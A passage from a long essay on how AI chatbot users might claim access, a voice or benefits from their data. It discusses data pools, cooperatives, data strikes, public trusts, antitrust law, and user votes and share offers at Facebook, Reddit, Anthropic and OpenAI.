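A developer that forgot to report would first get a reminder. If it ignored several, the group could withhold new chats for six months, and only then exclude it or go to court. This would work best if the pool kept growing. Some kinds of user data go stale quickly, as Cursor's constant retraining shows, and a developer that needs new chats has a reason to follow the rules. If the group published everything at once, it would lose that leverage.

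Most disputes would be small. Two members might disagree about a spelling, or a mother might find her son's name in a chat. Three members could hear each complaint within a week and take the chat down in the meantime.

The law would have to allow all this. Hanka can already take her personal data elsewhere, but OpenAI bans using ChatGPT's answers to develop a competing model, so a pool meant for rival developers might have to contain only what members typed. The group would also need a legal body to hold licences and sign contracts. Ostrom found that groups without official recognition could survive but had to rely almost entirely on unanimous decisions, because anyone who lost a vote could call in the authorities.

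A pool of 200 people can't afford its own lawyer, but it could share a lawyer, servers and privacy software with pools for Lower Sorbian, Frisian and Breton, while each group kept control over its own language. Jernite and colleagues propose a similar structure on a global scale. Their "Data Stewardship Organization" would bring together developers, rights holders and the people the data describes, and local values would take precedence in local decisions. They developed the plan in a workshop with over 1,000 participants from 60 countries, and drew the values from its working documents and from human rights texts. The plan is good evidence of what those participants thought was fair, but it doesn't show that the structure would work.

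### Where the comparison with a pasture fails

Ostrom derived her principles from small groups of fairly similar people. Hess and Ostrom say that further research is needed on whether the principles apply to something as large and complex as a knowledge commons. A small fine works on a pasture partly because the offender will meet the other herders again. ChatGPT's users mostly don't know one another and can open a new account in a minute. The Upper Sorbian pool might be small enough for the principles to help, but a pool of everyone's English chats almost certainly wouldn't be. Dividing it into local groups would help only if the members of each group had something in common besides using the same product.

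Herders can also keep a rule-breaker's cows off the grass, but a pool can't take chats back from a developer who has downloaded them. A member who leaves can't fully withdraw her chats either, because copies remain on other people's computers. The pool could keep the data on its own servers and require developers to train there. It could also use federated learning, in which each member's computer trains the model on local data and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. Both would cost more than putting a file online, and neither would remove what a finished model had already learned.

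The company still has its own copy of the chats, which is a more awkward problem for Hanka. Fishers who close a bay can keep out a trawler, but the Sorbian group can't withhold chats from the company that recorded them. The group has leverage over rival developers, but over the original company only if members add something new, such as expert checks of each sentence. The pool therefore gives Hanka no claim on the model her chats may already have improved.

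Chats also mention people who never joined the pool. If Hanka asked how to help a pupil with a stammer, the pupil has an interest in that chat but no vote in the pool. Ostrom's principle that people affected by the rules should help to change them would require including him, which is hardly possible without revealing who he is. A majority of members shouldn't be able to decide this for him. The pool would do better with a fixed rule against accepting chats about identifiable people, even though it would lose some useful chats.

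### Five existing pools

The closest existing project to Hanka's pool is ShareLM, which Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) describe in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*. A volunteer installs a browser extension that records chats on supported sites and displays a banner while recording. The chats stay on the volunteer's computer for 24 hours, during which the volunteer can rate or delete them. The extension then uploads the rest, and a program removes names, addresses and phone numbers from the chats before the researchers publish them. The table compares ShareLM with four better-known pools.

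| Pool | Contents | Consent | Terms for users of the data | Who decides | What contributors received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareLM | Over 2.3 million conversations, mostly from older datasets | Volunteers install the extension; older datasets vary | Mostly open licences | The research team | Control over uploads; a count of donated chats was planned |
| WildChat | Over a million conversations with ChatGPT | Users agreed to share their logs | Open, with terms to accept before downloading (2024) | The researchers who collected it | Free use of the chatbot |
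| LMSYS-Chat-1M | A million conversations with 25 models | Users accepted the website's terms | No passing on copies; LMSYS can demand deletion | LMSYS, a research group | Free use of the models |
| OpenAssistant | About 161,000 messages; volunteers wrote both sides | Volunteers wrote for the project | Open licence | The project's organisers | Openly released models |
| Common Voice | Recorded speech in over 100 languages | Volunteers read sentences aloud | Public domain | Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser | Recordings that anyone can use |

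The pools do fairly well on consent. LMSYS's and WildChat's users also knew what they were getting in return. OpenAssistant largely avoided the problem of private chats because its volunteers wrote conversations for publication, playing both the user and the assistant. That probably also made the conversations less like those people have when they need something.

None of the five appears to give contributors a vote on the licence or on who may use the data. By Ostrom's third principle, they are closer to public libraries than to commons. Penalties are also crude. LMSYS can tell a developer to delete its copy, but it can't easily check that the developer has done so. ShareLM's contributors can ask the team to remove a published chat, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn that someone has very likely saved an older version by then.

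Researchers have made good use of these pools, as the experiments with WildChat show, and Meta trained a speech model partly on Common Voice. Companies that already had plenty of data and computers could profit from the donations without owing the donors anything. Many of LMSYS's conversations came from the website Chatbot Arena, whose team turned the site into a company in 2025 and raised $100 million from investors. The site's users had received free access to the models, and nobody had promised them a share.

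A pool's survival seems to depend more on practical matters than on votes. ShareGPT, an earlier extension for ChatGPT users, collected over 400,000 conversations but had released only 90,000 as a dataset when its interface shut down, according to Don-Yehiya and colleagues. A similar project called Collective Cognition is also inactive. Common Voice, which is backed by a well-known organisation, has run since 2017 without giving its contributors a vote. These few cases can't prove that money for hosting matters more than a say in the rules, but they suggest Hanka's group should settle who pays for the server before it writes a constitution.

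It is also unclear how many people would join. ShareLM's designers tested the extension on ten people, who rated its installation 4.8 out of 5 on average. This shows that the extension is easy to install but doesn't show that many people want it, and the designers acknowledged in 2024 that it still had few users. Hanka could contribute to Common Voice today, since Upper Sorbian is one of its languages, but it collects sentences that people read aloud and offers no way to submit a year of corrections.

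### A map of AI commons

In June 2026, Garrido-Merchán tried to classify all such projects in a single scheme. The scheme divides AI into five layers (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) and crosses them with Ostrom's eight principles, which gives 40 combinations. Garrido-Merchán also describes ten typical arrangements, including data cooperatives, public supercomputers and groups that build open-weight models, and rates how developed each combination is on a four-point scale. Data is the most developed layer by this rating. Graduated penalties are the least developed function, which fits the pools above.

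The scheme is a useful checklist for anyone starting a pool, because it covers several matters besides consent and licences. However, the ratings are one researcher's judgment, and the paper calls the result "a map, not a measurement". The paper includes no pool of donated chats. Its nearest example is Common Voice, which it describes as one of the cleanest cases of volunteers jointly producing training data.

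Garrido-Merchán defines a commons-governed institution as one where a community decides under its own rules, but doesn't list collective choice among the strengths of open datasets like Common Voice, which the scheme includes as examples. Either the definition is too strict or some of the examples don't belong. This matters for a voice claim, because a company could give away a dataset, call it a commons and keep every decision for itself.

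The paper's main claim is that lasting AI commons combine several layers, and the reasoning is plausible. If the Sorbian group has chats but no computers, it must find a developer to train a model, and that developer can then charge a subscription for it. A group that also had time on a public supercomputer could insist on keeping the weights. But the paper gives no figures for how long any of its examples lasted. One of its examples of durability is BLOOM, a language model whose makers used a public supercomputer and released the weights. BLOOM came out of the workshop in which Jernite and colleagues took part, which was planned to last a year. Common Voice, which the scheme assigns to only two layers, has lasted far longer. To test the claim, researchers would have to record the rules of several dozen new pools before anyone knew which would succeed, then count how many were still running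 ten years later.

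## Data cooperatives, trusts and collective bargaining

Before Hanka's group of 200 speakers can negotiate with a chatbot company, it needs to authorize someone to sign a contract for all of them, such as a data cooperative, a data union or a trust. In principle, any of these could negotiate access (free accounts), a voice (a say in spelling decisions) or a benefit (a yearly fee). If the company signs, it owes the members what it promised, whether or not their past corrections had earned them anything, but it is difficult to give the company a reason to sign.

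### Who holds the data and who votes

A data cooperative belongs to its members, who usually have one vote each, however much data they supply. In 2019 Thomas Hardjono and Alex Pentland described a version in which members keep copies of their data in personal stores and decide what to add, remove or share. The cooperative has a fiduciary duty to put its members' interests first. *Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) adds that it should look after the pooled data without owning it. The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 named data cooperatives among the intermediaries it regulates, and barred intermediaries from using the data for their own purposes.

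A data union mainly bargains with outsiders. Its members authorise it to seek better pay, stronger privacy or an easier way to move their data, and it may never hold the data itself. If Hanka joined one, she could vote on a proposed deal but might have no part in managing the data afterwards.

In a trust, trustees control the data and must use it for the benefit of the people named in the trust's founding deed. Delacroix and Lawrence proposed trusts as a way to exercise people's data rights for them, according to *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023). A trustee could, for instance, send a company 200 objections to training on the same morning. Hanka wouldn't have to attend meetings, but she probably wouldn't have a vote either.

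| | Cooperative | Union | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | Members, or the cooperative for them | Often the members, who pool it to negotiate | Trustees |
| Who owes duties to whom | The cooperative's leaders to its members | Negotiators to the members who authorised them | Trustees to the people named in the deed |
| Who votes | Members, usually one vote each | Members, on what to demand | Usually only the trustees |
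| Where money can come from | Selling data or services | Payments from companies | Whatever the deed allows, such as licence fees |

These labels are only a rough guide. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, set up what it calls a data trust to manage its own patients' records. That is very different from patients appointing a trustee to bargain with the hospital. Hanka's group would need to read an organization's rules as well as its name.

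A cooperative gives its members the most direct say, but Mendonça and colleagues warn that large, mixed memberships can reach deadlock. Chatbot users may find it harder to agree than farmers in a cooperative, who share a trade. One user may want strict privacy while another wants to sell everything. An elected council could decide faster, but each member would have less say. A cooperative of a million ChatGPT users would need such a council, though the 200 Sorbian speakers could probably manage without one.

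### How data cooperatives have fared

The best-known data cooperative is MIDATA in Switzerland, which mainly handles health data. People store their records on its platform and decide which doctors and researchers may see them, and a general assembly governs the organisation. It was still active in June 2026, according to *MIDATA Genossenschaft*, a company-information page on Onlineinfo.ch that reproduces its legal purpose. The platform is also open to non-members, so people can supply data without having a vote. One of MIDATA's aims is to persuade more account holders to become members.

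MIDATA is a non-profit, so it mostly offers people useful services and control over their records rather than a share of earnings. Its survival is encouraging, but a company register doesn't record how many people use the platform or whether it covers its costs.

JoinData, a Dutch cooperative, lets farmers decide which businesses may use data from their farms. Mendonça and colleagues present it as a defence against lock-in, because the farmers' data no longer depends on one technology supplier. Farmers can also refuse, because the Data Act requires a tractor manufacturer to get their agreement before using their data. A chatbot company usually gets users' permission through its standard terms, before any cooperative can intervene.

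Driver's Seat, an American cooperative founded in 2019, came closest to selling its members' data as a business. Ride-hail drivers and delivery workers used its app to record their hours and earnings. The app was free, and the cooperative sold the combined data to city governments, according to Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021). DRK Foundation's *Model & Strategy* explains that governments were meant to use the data to plan and to make and enforce policy.

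Drivers also learned which platforms paid best and when to work. Mozilla Foundation's *Gig workers find solidarity through data* reports that members were often stunned by what they found, but this comes from a co-founder, and the foundation funded the project. By March 2024, the Platform Co-op Directory listed Driver's Seat with 10 members and described it as in a phase of "reflection and introspection". The directory listed its problems as finding funding and competing for market share. The figure of 10 may exclude drivers who used the app without formally joining.

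The comparisons that helped drivers did not require a buyer for their data. Hanka's group could similarly use its pooled chats to find out which chatbot handles the dual best, then recommend it to schools. That would benefit members even if no developer paid for the data.

None of these three cooperatives trades in conversations with AI. Patients, farmers and drivers also have data that a particular buyer can't easily get elsewhere, while the chatbot company already has Hanka's chats.

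### What members can still withhold

Opting out has no effect on a model that has already trained on the data. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) makes this point about creative works. A cooperative can therefore bargain only with what its members have yet to provide, such as future corrections, careful checks by fluent speakers, and subscriptions.

*Data Leverage* (2020) uses the term "data strike" for withholding or deleting data so that a company has less to train on. Hanka could strike by turning off the training setting and no longer rating replies, while still using the chatbot for her worksheets. In a boycott, she would stop using it altogether. A strike is much easier to join than a boycott, especially for people who depend on the product.

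Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated both on a film recommendation system to measure how much damage each would do. Their main dataset contained a million ratings by 6,040 people. They removed some people's ratings, retrained the system and had it rank films for each user. If a user had liked ten of the films being tested, they counted how many of those ten the system put in its top ten. They repeated the experiment 250 times for each size of strike, with different people taking part.

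| What 30% of users do | Liked films the system finds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.4% |
| Strike: delete their data but keep using the system | 76.7% |
| Boycott: delete their data and leave | 53.9% |

The boycott's effect looks large mainly because the score counts every film that departing users would have liked as a loss. The strike removed half of the advantage of personal recommendations over showing everyone the films with the highest average ratings, which would have scored about 76.0%, even though its effect looks small. With 37.5% of users on strike, the system performed no better than a method from 1999.

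Much of that damage fell on the strikers, who had deleted their histories and so could no longer get personal recommendations. Users who didn't strike lost 25.4% of the benefit of personalisation. In a second dataset with 20 million ratings, non-strikers lost only 4.2% in a 30% strike, and 77% of users would have had to strike to do as much harm as 30% did in the smaller dataset. The larger dataset contained more people with similar tastes, so losing any one of them affected the recommendations less.

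### How many chatbot users would have to strike

Nobody has found the equivalent threshold for a leading chatbot, but it is probably very high. Chatbots have far more users than the film service, and developers don't need every conversation. Tencent's team trained its coding model on examples equivalent to less than 2% of one day's requests. A company that needs only 2% of its chats could lose 98% of its contributors and still have enough data, provided the remaining users asked for the same variety of things.

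Similar evidence comes from websites that block the programs AI companies use to collect text. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared language models trained with and without pages from these sites, and found that developers could respect the refusals and still train capable models. The models were small enough for a university to afford, and the result could change if many more sites refused. Still, it suggests that chatbot users would gain little bargaining power by refusing en masse to let companies train on their conversations.

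A smaller group may have more influence over the part of the model that concerns it. When half of the women in the film experiment went on strike, the score for the remaining women fell by 0.38%, about four times the fall for everyone else. For users under 18, the difference was ninefold. These effects are small and not always in the expected direction. When half of the artists struck, recommendations for the other artists improved slightly.

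A small language community has the most power over how well a model handles its language, which is the feature the community needs most and the company needs least. A targeted strike could therefore hurt Hanka's group. If 101 of the 1,000 Upper Sorbian speakers in the invented example strike, the model gets worse at the language and the company loses €50,000 a year. The company might easily decide that this is cheaper than negotiating. That would leave bad worksheets and letters for all the speakers, including the 899 who didn't strike and people like Hanka's aunt who never use a chatbot.

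Turnout is another problem. In *How Do People Change Their Technology Use in Protest?*, 30% of American web users surveyed in 2019 said they were protesting against at least one large technology company. Their most common reasons were business models that profit from user data and concern about privacy. But the question covered several companies and many kinds of protest, so a strike against one chatbot would presumably attract far fewer people.

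Default settings may matter more than campaigning. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) found that a single platform's default setting produced about three quarters of the refusals of AI training on lists of Czech and Slovak websites. Most of those site owners had probably never made the choice themselves. If a browser or an education ministry could switch off chatbot training for all its users, it might achieve more than a data union could, and much faster. A union could spend its time persuading such organisations rather than individual users.

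Leaving costs the company more, but it also requires many users. The campaign to keep GPT-4o threatened mass cancellations. If all 800,000 people who may have chosen the model each day had cancelled subscriptions costing $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $192 million a year, or less than 0.4% of its annualised revenue of $50 billion. A company can survive that loss, although it might make a cheap concession to avoid it.

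*Contesting Algorithmic Systems*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that even small groups of users can steer what a platform's algorithm learns if they agree on how to change their data. For example, Sorbian speakers might all correct a model's spelling of a word in the same way. That would give them some influence without the company's consent, but a filter could discard their corrections, and another group could use the same tactic to spread a mistake.

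### Taking the chats to a rival

Hanka can give a competitor a copy of her chats even though the company has one too. Researchers call this conscious data contribution. *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?* (Vincent and Hecht, 2021) simulated its effects. In some of the simulations, a small rival that received data from 20% of users got 80% of the way to the larger company's best performance.

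Giving data to a competitor can be more effective than a data strike because the first examples usually improve a model much more than later ones. If 20% of the data produces 80% of the improvement, the established company loses only a fifth of the total improvement when 80% of users strike. If the other 20% also give their data to a newcomer, the newcomer gets four fifths of it. A union with limited membership would therefore do better to help a competitor than to withhold data from the market leader.

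Libon, Bhange and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation*. They imagined four communities that export their questions, the chatbot's answers and its written reasoning, then pool them to train a smaller model. A set of exam-style questions, such as mathematics problems or true-or-false questions, stood in for each community. They trained the much smaller T5-base on answers from Llama 3 70B, a large open-weight model.

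Every community got better results on its own questions by joining another than by training alone, and the mathematics community gained the most. Including the reasoning helped with common-sense questions but made little difference to mathematics. Detailed reasoning worked no better than a summary, so contributors might be able to leave out private details without making the data less useful. A pool also needs varied members, because a model trained only on multiple-choice questions got every true-or-false question wrong in some tests.

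Real chats are messier than exam questions, and the legal argument is weaker than the experiment. Libon and colleagues argue that a chatbot's answers and reasoning may count as the user's personal data, which EU law lets people move to another provider. But that right covers data a person has provided, and a company could reply that its model wrote the answers. OpenAI's ban on using its models' answers to train rivals would also apply. Companies could also make their models' answers harder to learn from. A pool of Hanka's own sentences would avoid most of these problems, but it would be less useful for training a rival.

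### A public trust for training data

Chan and colleagues propose using state power to solve the bargaining problem. A national trust would collect text from the web, obtain feedback from paid annotators, and license both to commercial developers for a percentage of the revenue from their models. The money would support people who create material for the web, such as artists, and could help those who lose work to AI. The trustees would act for the public, report to the legislature, and be as independent of the government of the day as a central bank.

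Conversations are harder to include because they sit on the companies' servers. Chan and colleagues suggest two ways of obtaining them. Users could choose to transfer their data, perhaps through a prompt that companies would have to show them, although many would ignore it. Alternatively, the government could order companies to hand over its citizens' data. They consider this less radical than it sounds because private companies already control the data with little accountability.

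That argument is weaker for chats than for most other data. Someone who tells a chatbot about an illness may not want a public body to have a copy as well. Chan's team worries that a government might pressure the trust into supplying data for a model used by its intelligence services, which could be much worse with private conversations than with public web pages.

The trust would also need to know whether a developer had trained on anything else. Planted phrases, like those the Sorbian pool could use, would show that a developer had used the trust's data, but not whether it had added data of its own. To find out, the trust would ask for copies of the weights saved at intervals during training and a record of the data used in each interval. It would then repeat some stretches of the training and check that they led to nearly the same weights.

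Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this method is expensive and offers no formal guarantee against cheating. They also apply it to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which developers use to update models after release. That would be a heavy burden, because at Cursor's pace of updates the trust would have to check at least 12 versions of a single autocomplete model every day.

A trust with legal powers wouldn't need to organise a strike, because a developer couldn't sell its model without a licence. It also wouldn't need to measure each person's contribution. But it would act for the public as a whole, so Hanka would get no payment or vote for her corrections, and no right to use the model. The trust's bargaining power might shrink as developers learn to replace human data with model-generated text and ratings, so Chan's team recommended setting it up early.

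### A stake in return for feedback

In *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, Huang and Siddarth (2023) propose giving users an ownership stake or governance rights in return for feedback that improves a model, which is closer to what a contributor like Hanka might want. They mention that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had shown interest in giving "credits" to people whose feedback improved ChatGPT. Credits for using the model would satisfy an access claim, an ownership stake would satisfy a benefit claim, and governance rights would satisfy a voice claim.

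The proposal takes up only a few paragraphs and leaves important details for later research. If a company gave a share for every rating, people could rate hundreds of replies without reading them. If it rewarded only useful feedback, it would have to identify it, and the GPT-4o update showed how badly popular ratings can mislead. Huang and Siddarth object to paying individuals for data because it favours those who spend the most time online. The same objection applies to shares or votes that depend on the amount of feedback. A company could avoid this problem by giving each contributor one vote, but would then have to decide how much feedback makes someone a contributor.

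An exchange of this kind also requires an offer before the work begins, so it would not cover the year of corrections Hanka has already made. It would probably leave out implicit feedback too, such as the times she just rephrased a question, because a company has little reason to buy what it already gets for free.

A group with special knowledge is in a stronger position. Huang and Siddarth also suggest that experts could supply training data, and that artists might train and govern an image model together. Hanka's group could compile a carefully checked collection of Upper Sorbian sentences and withhold it until a developer agreed to terms. Both sides would know what the speakers were contributing, and the developer wouldn't already have a copy. The group could ask for free accounts for schools and a say in the spelling, which might cost the developer less than a share of its revenue.

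### Collective bargaining and antitrust law

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, extend the idea of bargaining to everyone who produces information. They focus mostly on journalists, researchers and artists, but explicitly include user records from products such as chatbots. They argue that because information sells so cheaply, the companies best able to process it capture most of its value. They want trusted intermediaries to hold large pools of information and negotiate over payment, how developers may use the information, and what developers must report.

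The plan works only if producers can stop developers from getting the same information without negotiating. A newspaper can put its articles behind a paywall, but chatbot users have no equivalent, because whatever they type goes to the company. They would need settings they could change as a group, or a law against training on their conversations by default. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* cites earlier research that recommended collective or representative consent for artists, but warns that refusals are hard to enforce while developers control the process for refusing.

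Antitrust law is a further obstacle, and Vincent, Prewitt and Li think it may be the most basic one. It generally forbids independent sellers from agreeing on a price or jointly refusing to sell until they get it. In 1983, about 100 lawyers in Washington, DC, who represented poor defendants stopped taking new cases to get higher fees. The city raised them, but the US Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) that the boycott was illegal price-fixing. It didn't matter that the lawyers had been badly paid, or that higher fees might have helped their clients.

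American antitrust law makes exceptions for employees' unions and for farmers who sell their crops together. Chatbot users aren't the company's employees, even if their conversations are a kind of work, and Congress hasn't given them an exception of their own. Their legal risk depends partly on what they demand. In the lawyers' case, the Supreme Court distinguished the civil rights boycott it had protected in 1982, because the lawyers were seeking higher pay for themselves. Users who switch off training to protest against human review of their chats (a voice claim) would therefore probably be safer than users who do it to obtain $5 each (a benefit claim).

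EU competition rules apply to businesses in Germany. Hanka, a teacher who changes a setting on her own account, is very unlikely to count as a business, but a cooperative that sells its members' chats might.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li ask regulators for a "safe harbor", a rule stating which joint ventures are legal, so that people can organise without fear of being sued. They concede that a group of producers could itself become a harmful cartel, which is easier to imagine of a union that controlled most of the world's medical conversations than of 200 Sorbian speakers. Until regulators provide such a rule, a cooperative could reduce its legal risk by letting members license their own chats separately, but a developer could then approach them one at a time and offer each a few cents.

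## Trials of giving users a vote or a financial stake

A few companies have let users vote or buy shares without a union or cooperative to bargain for them. These trials show what is workable and what companies will tolerate, but they can't show what companies owe anyone.

A company can put a question to people through a vote, a representative panel or a consultation. In a vote, everyone eligible may take part and the count decides the outcome. A representative panel is a small group that the organisers choose to resemble a larger population. In a consultation, the company collects opinions and then decides for itself. To choose between two Upper Sorbian spellings, a company could ballot every speaker who uses its chatbot, ask 30 speakers of different ages from different villages, or send Hanka a comment form. If it held the ballot and then called the result advisory, the vote would become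 a consultation.

### Facebook's votes on its own rules

Facebook began holding votes after a dispute over its new terms of service in February 2009. It withdrew the terms when a privacy group threatened to complain to the US Federal Trade Commission, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*. The company then drafted two replacement documents, gave users 30 days to review them, and held a four-day vote in April.

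According to DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012), Facebook put a proposed change to its privacy rules to a vote if the change drew more than 7,000 substantive comments. The result bound Facebook only if more than 30% of active users voted. The figures in the table come from the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009), a company statement in Benton's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, and East Idaho News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along with Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012).

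| Vote | Users | Votes cast | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 200 million | About 640,000 | 0.32% | About 75% for the new documents | Waived the threshold and adopted them |
| June 2012 | Over 900 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% for keeping the old rules | Treated the vote as advice and changed the rules |
| December 2012 | About 1 billion | 668,872 | 0.07% | 88% for keeping the old rules, including the right to vote | Ended user voting |

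Facebook waived its 30% turnout requirement when voters sided with the company but enforced it when they opposed the company. In 2009 Facebook had said it would lower the requirement, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, but it was still 30% three years later. Researchers had already called the first vote "democracy theatre", meant to ward off criticism rather than give users any power.

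That may be right, but the rules were also badly designed. As Facebook grew, the number of voters needed for a binding result rose from 60 million to 303 million, while the number of comments needed to trigger a vote stayed at 7,000. This made votes easier to trigger even as binding results became harder to reach. Facebook complained that the system had "incentivized the quantity of comments over their quality" (AFP's report, *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012)), which is plausible given that trigger. The threshold also gave people who supported a change a good reason not to vote, since their votes could only help to make a defeat binding.

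Publicity didn't raise turnout enough. Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote* reports that Facebook emailed more than a billion users about the last vote. Nearly twice as many people voted as in June, but Facebook would have needed about 450 times as many as it got. To cast an informed vote, users had to compare long legal documents, which few people will do for a website.

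The many users who didn't vote may not have been content with the changes, and the 589,141 who voted against them may not have represented most users, because people chose whether to vote and a privacy group had urged them to vote no. A random sample of 1,000 users, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, would have better measured what a billion people wanted.

Users got more from Facebook by complaining in February 2009 than by voting in 2012. Likewise, the people who protested about GPT-4o had no formal rights, but OpenAI restored the model for subscribers within days.

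### A model trained on the public's principles

Constitutional AI trains a model against a written list of principles, called a constitution, so that the developer relies less on people rating the model's answers. The developer normally writes the list. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had a sample of about 1,000 American adults supply the principles instead.

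*C3AI* (2025) describes a trial in which members of the public proposed guidelines for how an AI should behave and voted on them. The researchers selected guidelines according to the votes, then grouped and rewrote them by hand as a constitution. They trained a model on it and evaluated the model's political ideology, among other things.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the model trained on the public's proposals performed as well as the standard one or better. This is evidence against the worry that public participation leads to worse decisions, at least when researchers tidy up the proposals before training.

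The trial is weaker evidence that the participants got what they voted for. *C3AI* points out that nobody had investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution. Suppose Hanka had lived in the United States, joined the sample and proposed that a model should admit when it is unsure of a small language. Even if her guideline had won, she couldn't have told from the overall scores whether the model followed it, and she would have had to trust the researchers' rewording of it.

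She probably wouldn't have won. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants govern everyone. A majority can sensibly decide whether a chatbot should be polite, but it has no particular standing to decide how the model spells Upper Sorbian and is unlikely to use a vote on it.

The public's votes determined what went into the training of a research model, so the exercise was more than a consultation. But it gave the public no power over which products Anthropic offered its customers.

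### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI has asked for the public's views on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025 it said it had been running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported on a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide. The company found that their views largely agreed with the Model Spec, and it changed parts of the document where they differed.

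According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the level of agreement was 80%, and the changes included revisions to the guidelines on political content. The participants came from more than 50 countries and varied in age, gender, education and use of AI. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others, and set the rest aside on principle or because they weren't feasible. OpenAI also published the data, so outsiders can check its reading of the answers.

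The panel was in effect a consultation. The 80% is encouraging for OpenAI, but having a say matters most in the other 20%, where the company kept the final decision. It had also written the document the panel was responding to.

A panel of 1,000 people from 50 countries has an average of about 20 per country, which is too few to represent Germany, let alone Bautzen. If Upper Sorbian has 20,000 speakers, a random sample of 1,000 people from the world's eight billion would have about a 1 in 400 chance of including even one of them. A worldwide panel can find rules that most people accept, but for a question about one language, a company would need a separate panel of its speakers.

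### Voters, panellists and contributors

Neither Facebook nor the two AI developers chose anyone for having supplied data that improved a product. Facebook's voters had filled the site with posts and photographs, but they could vote because they had accounts, and someone who had never posted counted as much as someone who posted every day. Anthropic and OpenAI meant their panels to reflect a wider public.

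These trials therefore support a voice claim based on the all-affected principle much better than one based on contribution. They show that a company can ask a broad group of people about its rules without first working out whose data mattered. A worldwide survey like OpenAI's, for example, could include Hanka's aunt as well as Hanka. This removes a practical obstacle to giving people a say and a reason to limit that say to contributors.

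The trials did not show whether contributors would decide differently from other people. A company could find out fairly cheaply by asking two panels the same questions, with one panel drawn from users who allow training and the other from everybody else, including people who have never used a chatbot. If the answers matched, separate seats for contributors would make no difference. If they differed, the company would have to explain why it should prefer the contributors' answers, which the experiment couldn't do.

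The panels also considered only how a model should behave. A user who wants a say in subscription prices or in when the company retires a model would need a different kind of panel.

### Reddit's offer of shares

Reddit is a discussion site whose users write the posts and do most of the moderating. When it listed on the stock exchange in March 2024, it let some users, selected by their contributions, buy shares at the initial public offering (IPO) price. *Reddit's 'unusual' move to reward loyal users in its IPO* (Adamczyk, 2024) reported that the offer might go to 75,000 of the site's most loyal users.

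Reddit ranked users and moderators in tiers. According to InvestorPlace, users qualified for the top tier with at least 200,000 "karma", a score based on how others vote on their posts and comments. Moderators qualified with at least 5,000 moderating actions. The next tier began at 50,000 karma or 1,000 actions.

Reddit set aside 8% of the shares in its IPO for users and for friends and relatives of some employees and directors. Its finance chief told Axios that tens of thousands of people took part (*Reddit CFO says "tens of thousands" of users bought IPO shares*, 2024). Reddit and its employees sold 22 million shares at $34 each (Fortune, 2024), so the reserved 1.76 million were worth about $60 million. Split evenly among 75,000 people, that would have been 23 shares each, for about $800. The actual number per user was different, because not everyone took up the offer and some of the shares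 went to the friends and relatives. Reddit didn't disclose how many shares each group received.

Reddit offered users a chance to buy shares at $34, but didn't pay anyone for years of posting. A moderator without $800 to spare got nothing. The others benefited only if they could later sell for more than $34. KQED noted that they could sell immediately, while officers and employees had to wait. Reddit's shares rose on the first day of trading. Uber had earlier made a similar offer to its drivers, and its shares fell on the first day.

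The offer also gave users very little power. Reddit was worth $5.4 billion at the IPO price, so the reserved shares amounted to about 1.1% of the company.

Still, Reddit showed that a company can select contributors and offer them something without calculating what each person's work was worth. It used crude counts it already had. Karma measures popularity, and a count of moderating actions ranks someone who deletes 5,000 obvious advertisements above someone who settles 50 difficult disputes. A chatbot company could similarly count typed corrections. Hanka would rank high by that measure, but so would anyone who repeatedly submitted nonsense as corrections.

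### The Anthropic and OpenAI listings

Anthropic listed in November 2026 and sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). If it had set aside 8% for users, as Reddit did, they could have bought about 90 million shares. But the final prospectus describes no such programme, according to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*. Retail investors received less than 20% of the shares in the public offering. They applied through brokers, and using Claude gave them no advantage.

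The first trade, on 19 November, was at $111.50, and the price closed the next day at $88.91 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). A user with the right to buy ten shares at $83 would have been $285 ahead at the first trade but only $59 ahead at the next day's close. The value of such a right depends on market sentiment and is unrelated to what the user contributed.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before listing, describes five classes of share.

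| Class | Main holders | Share of profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary investors | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | Yes | None, except where the law requires it |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

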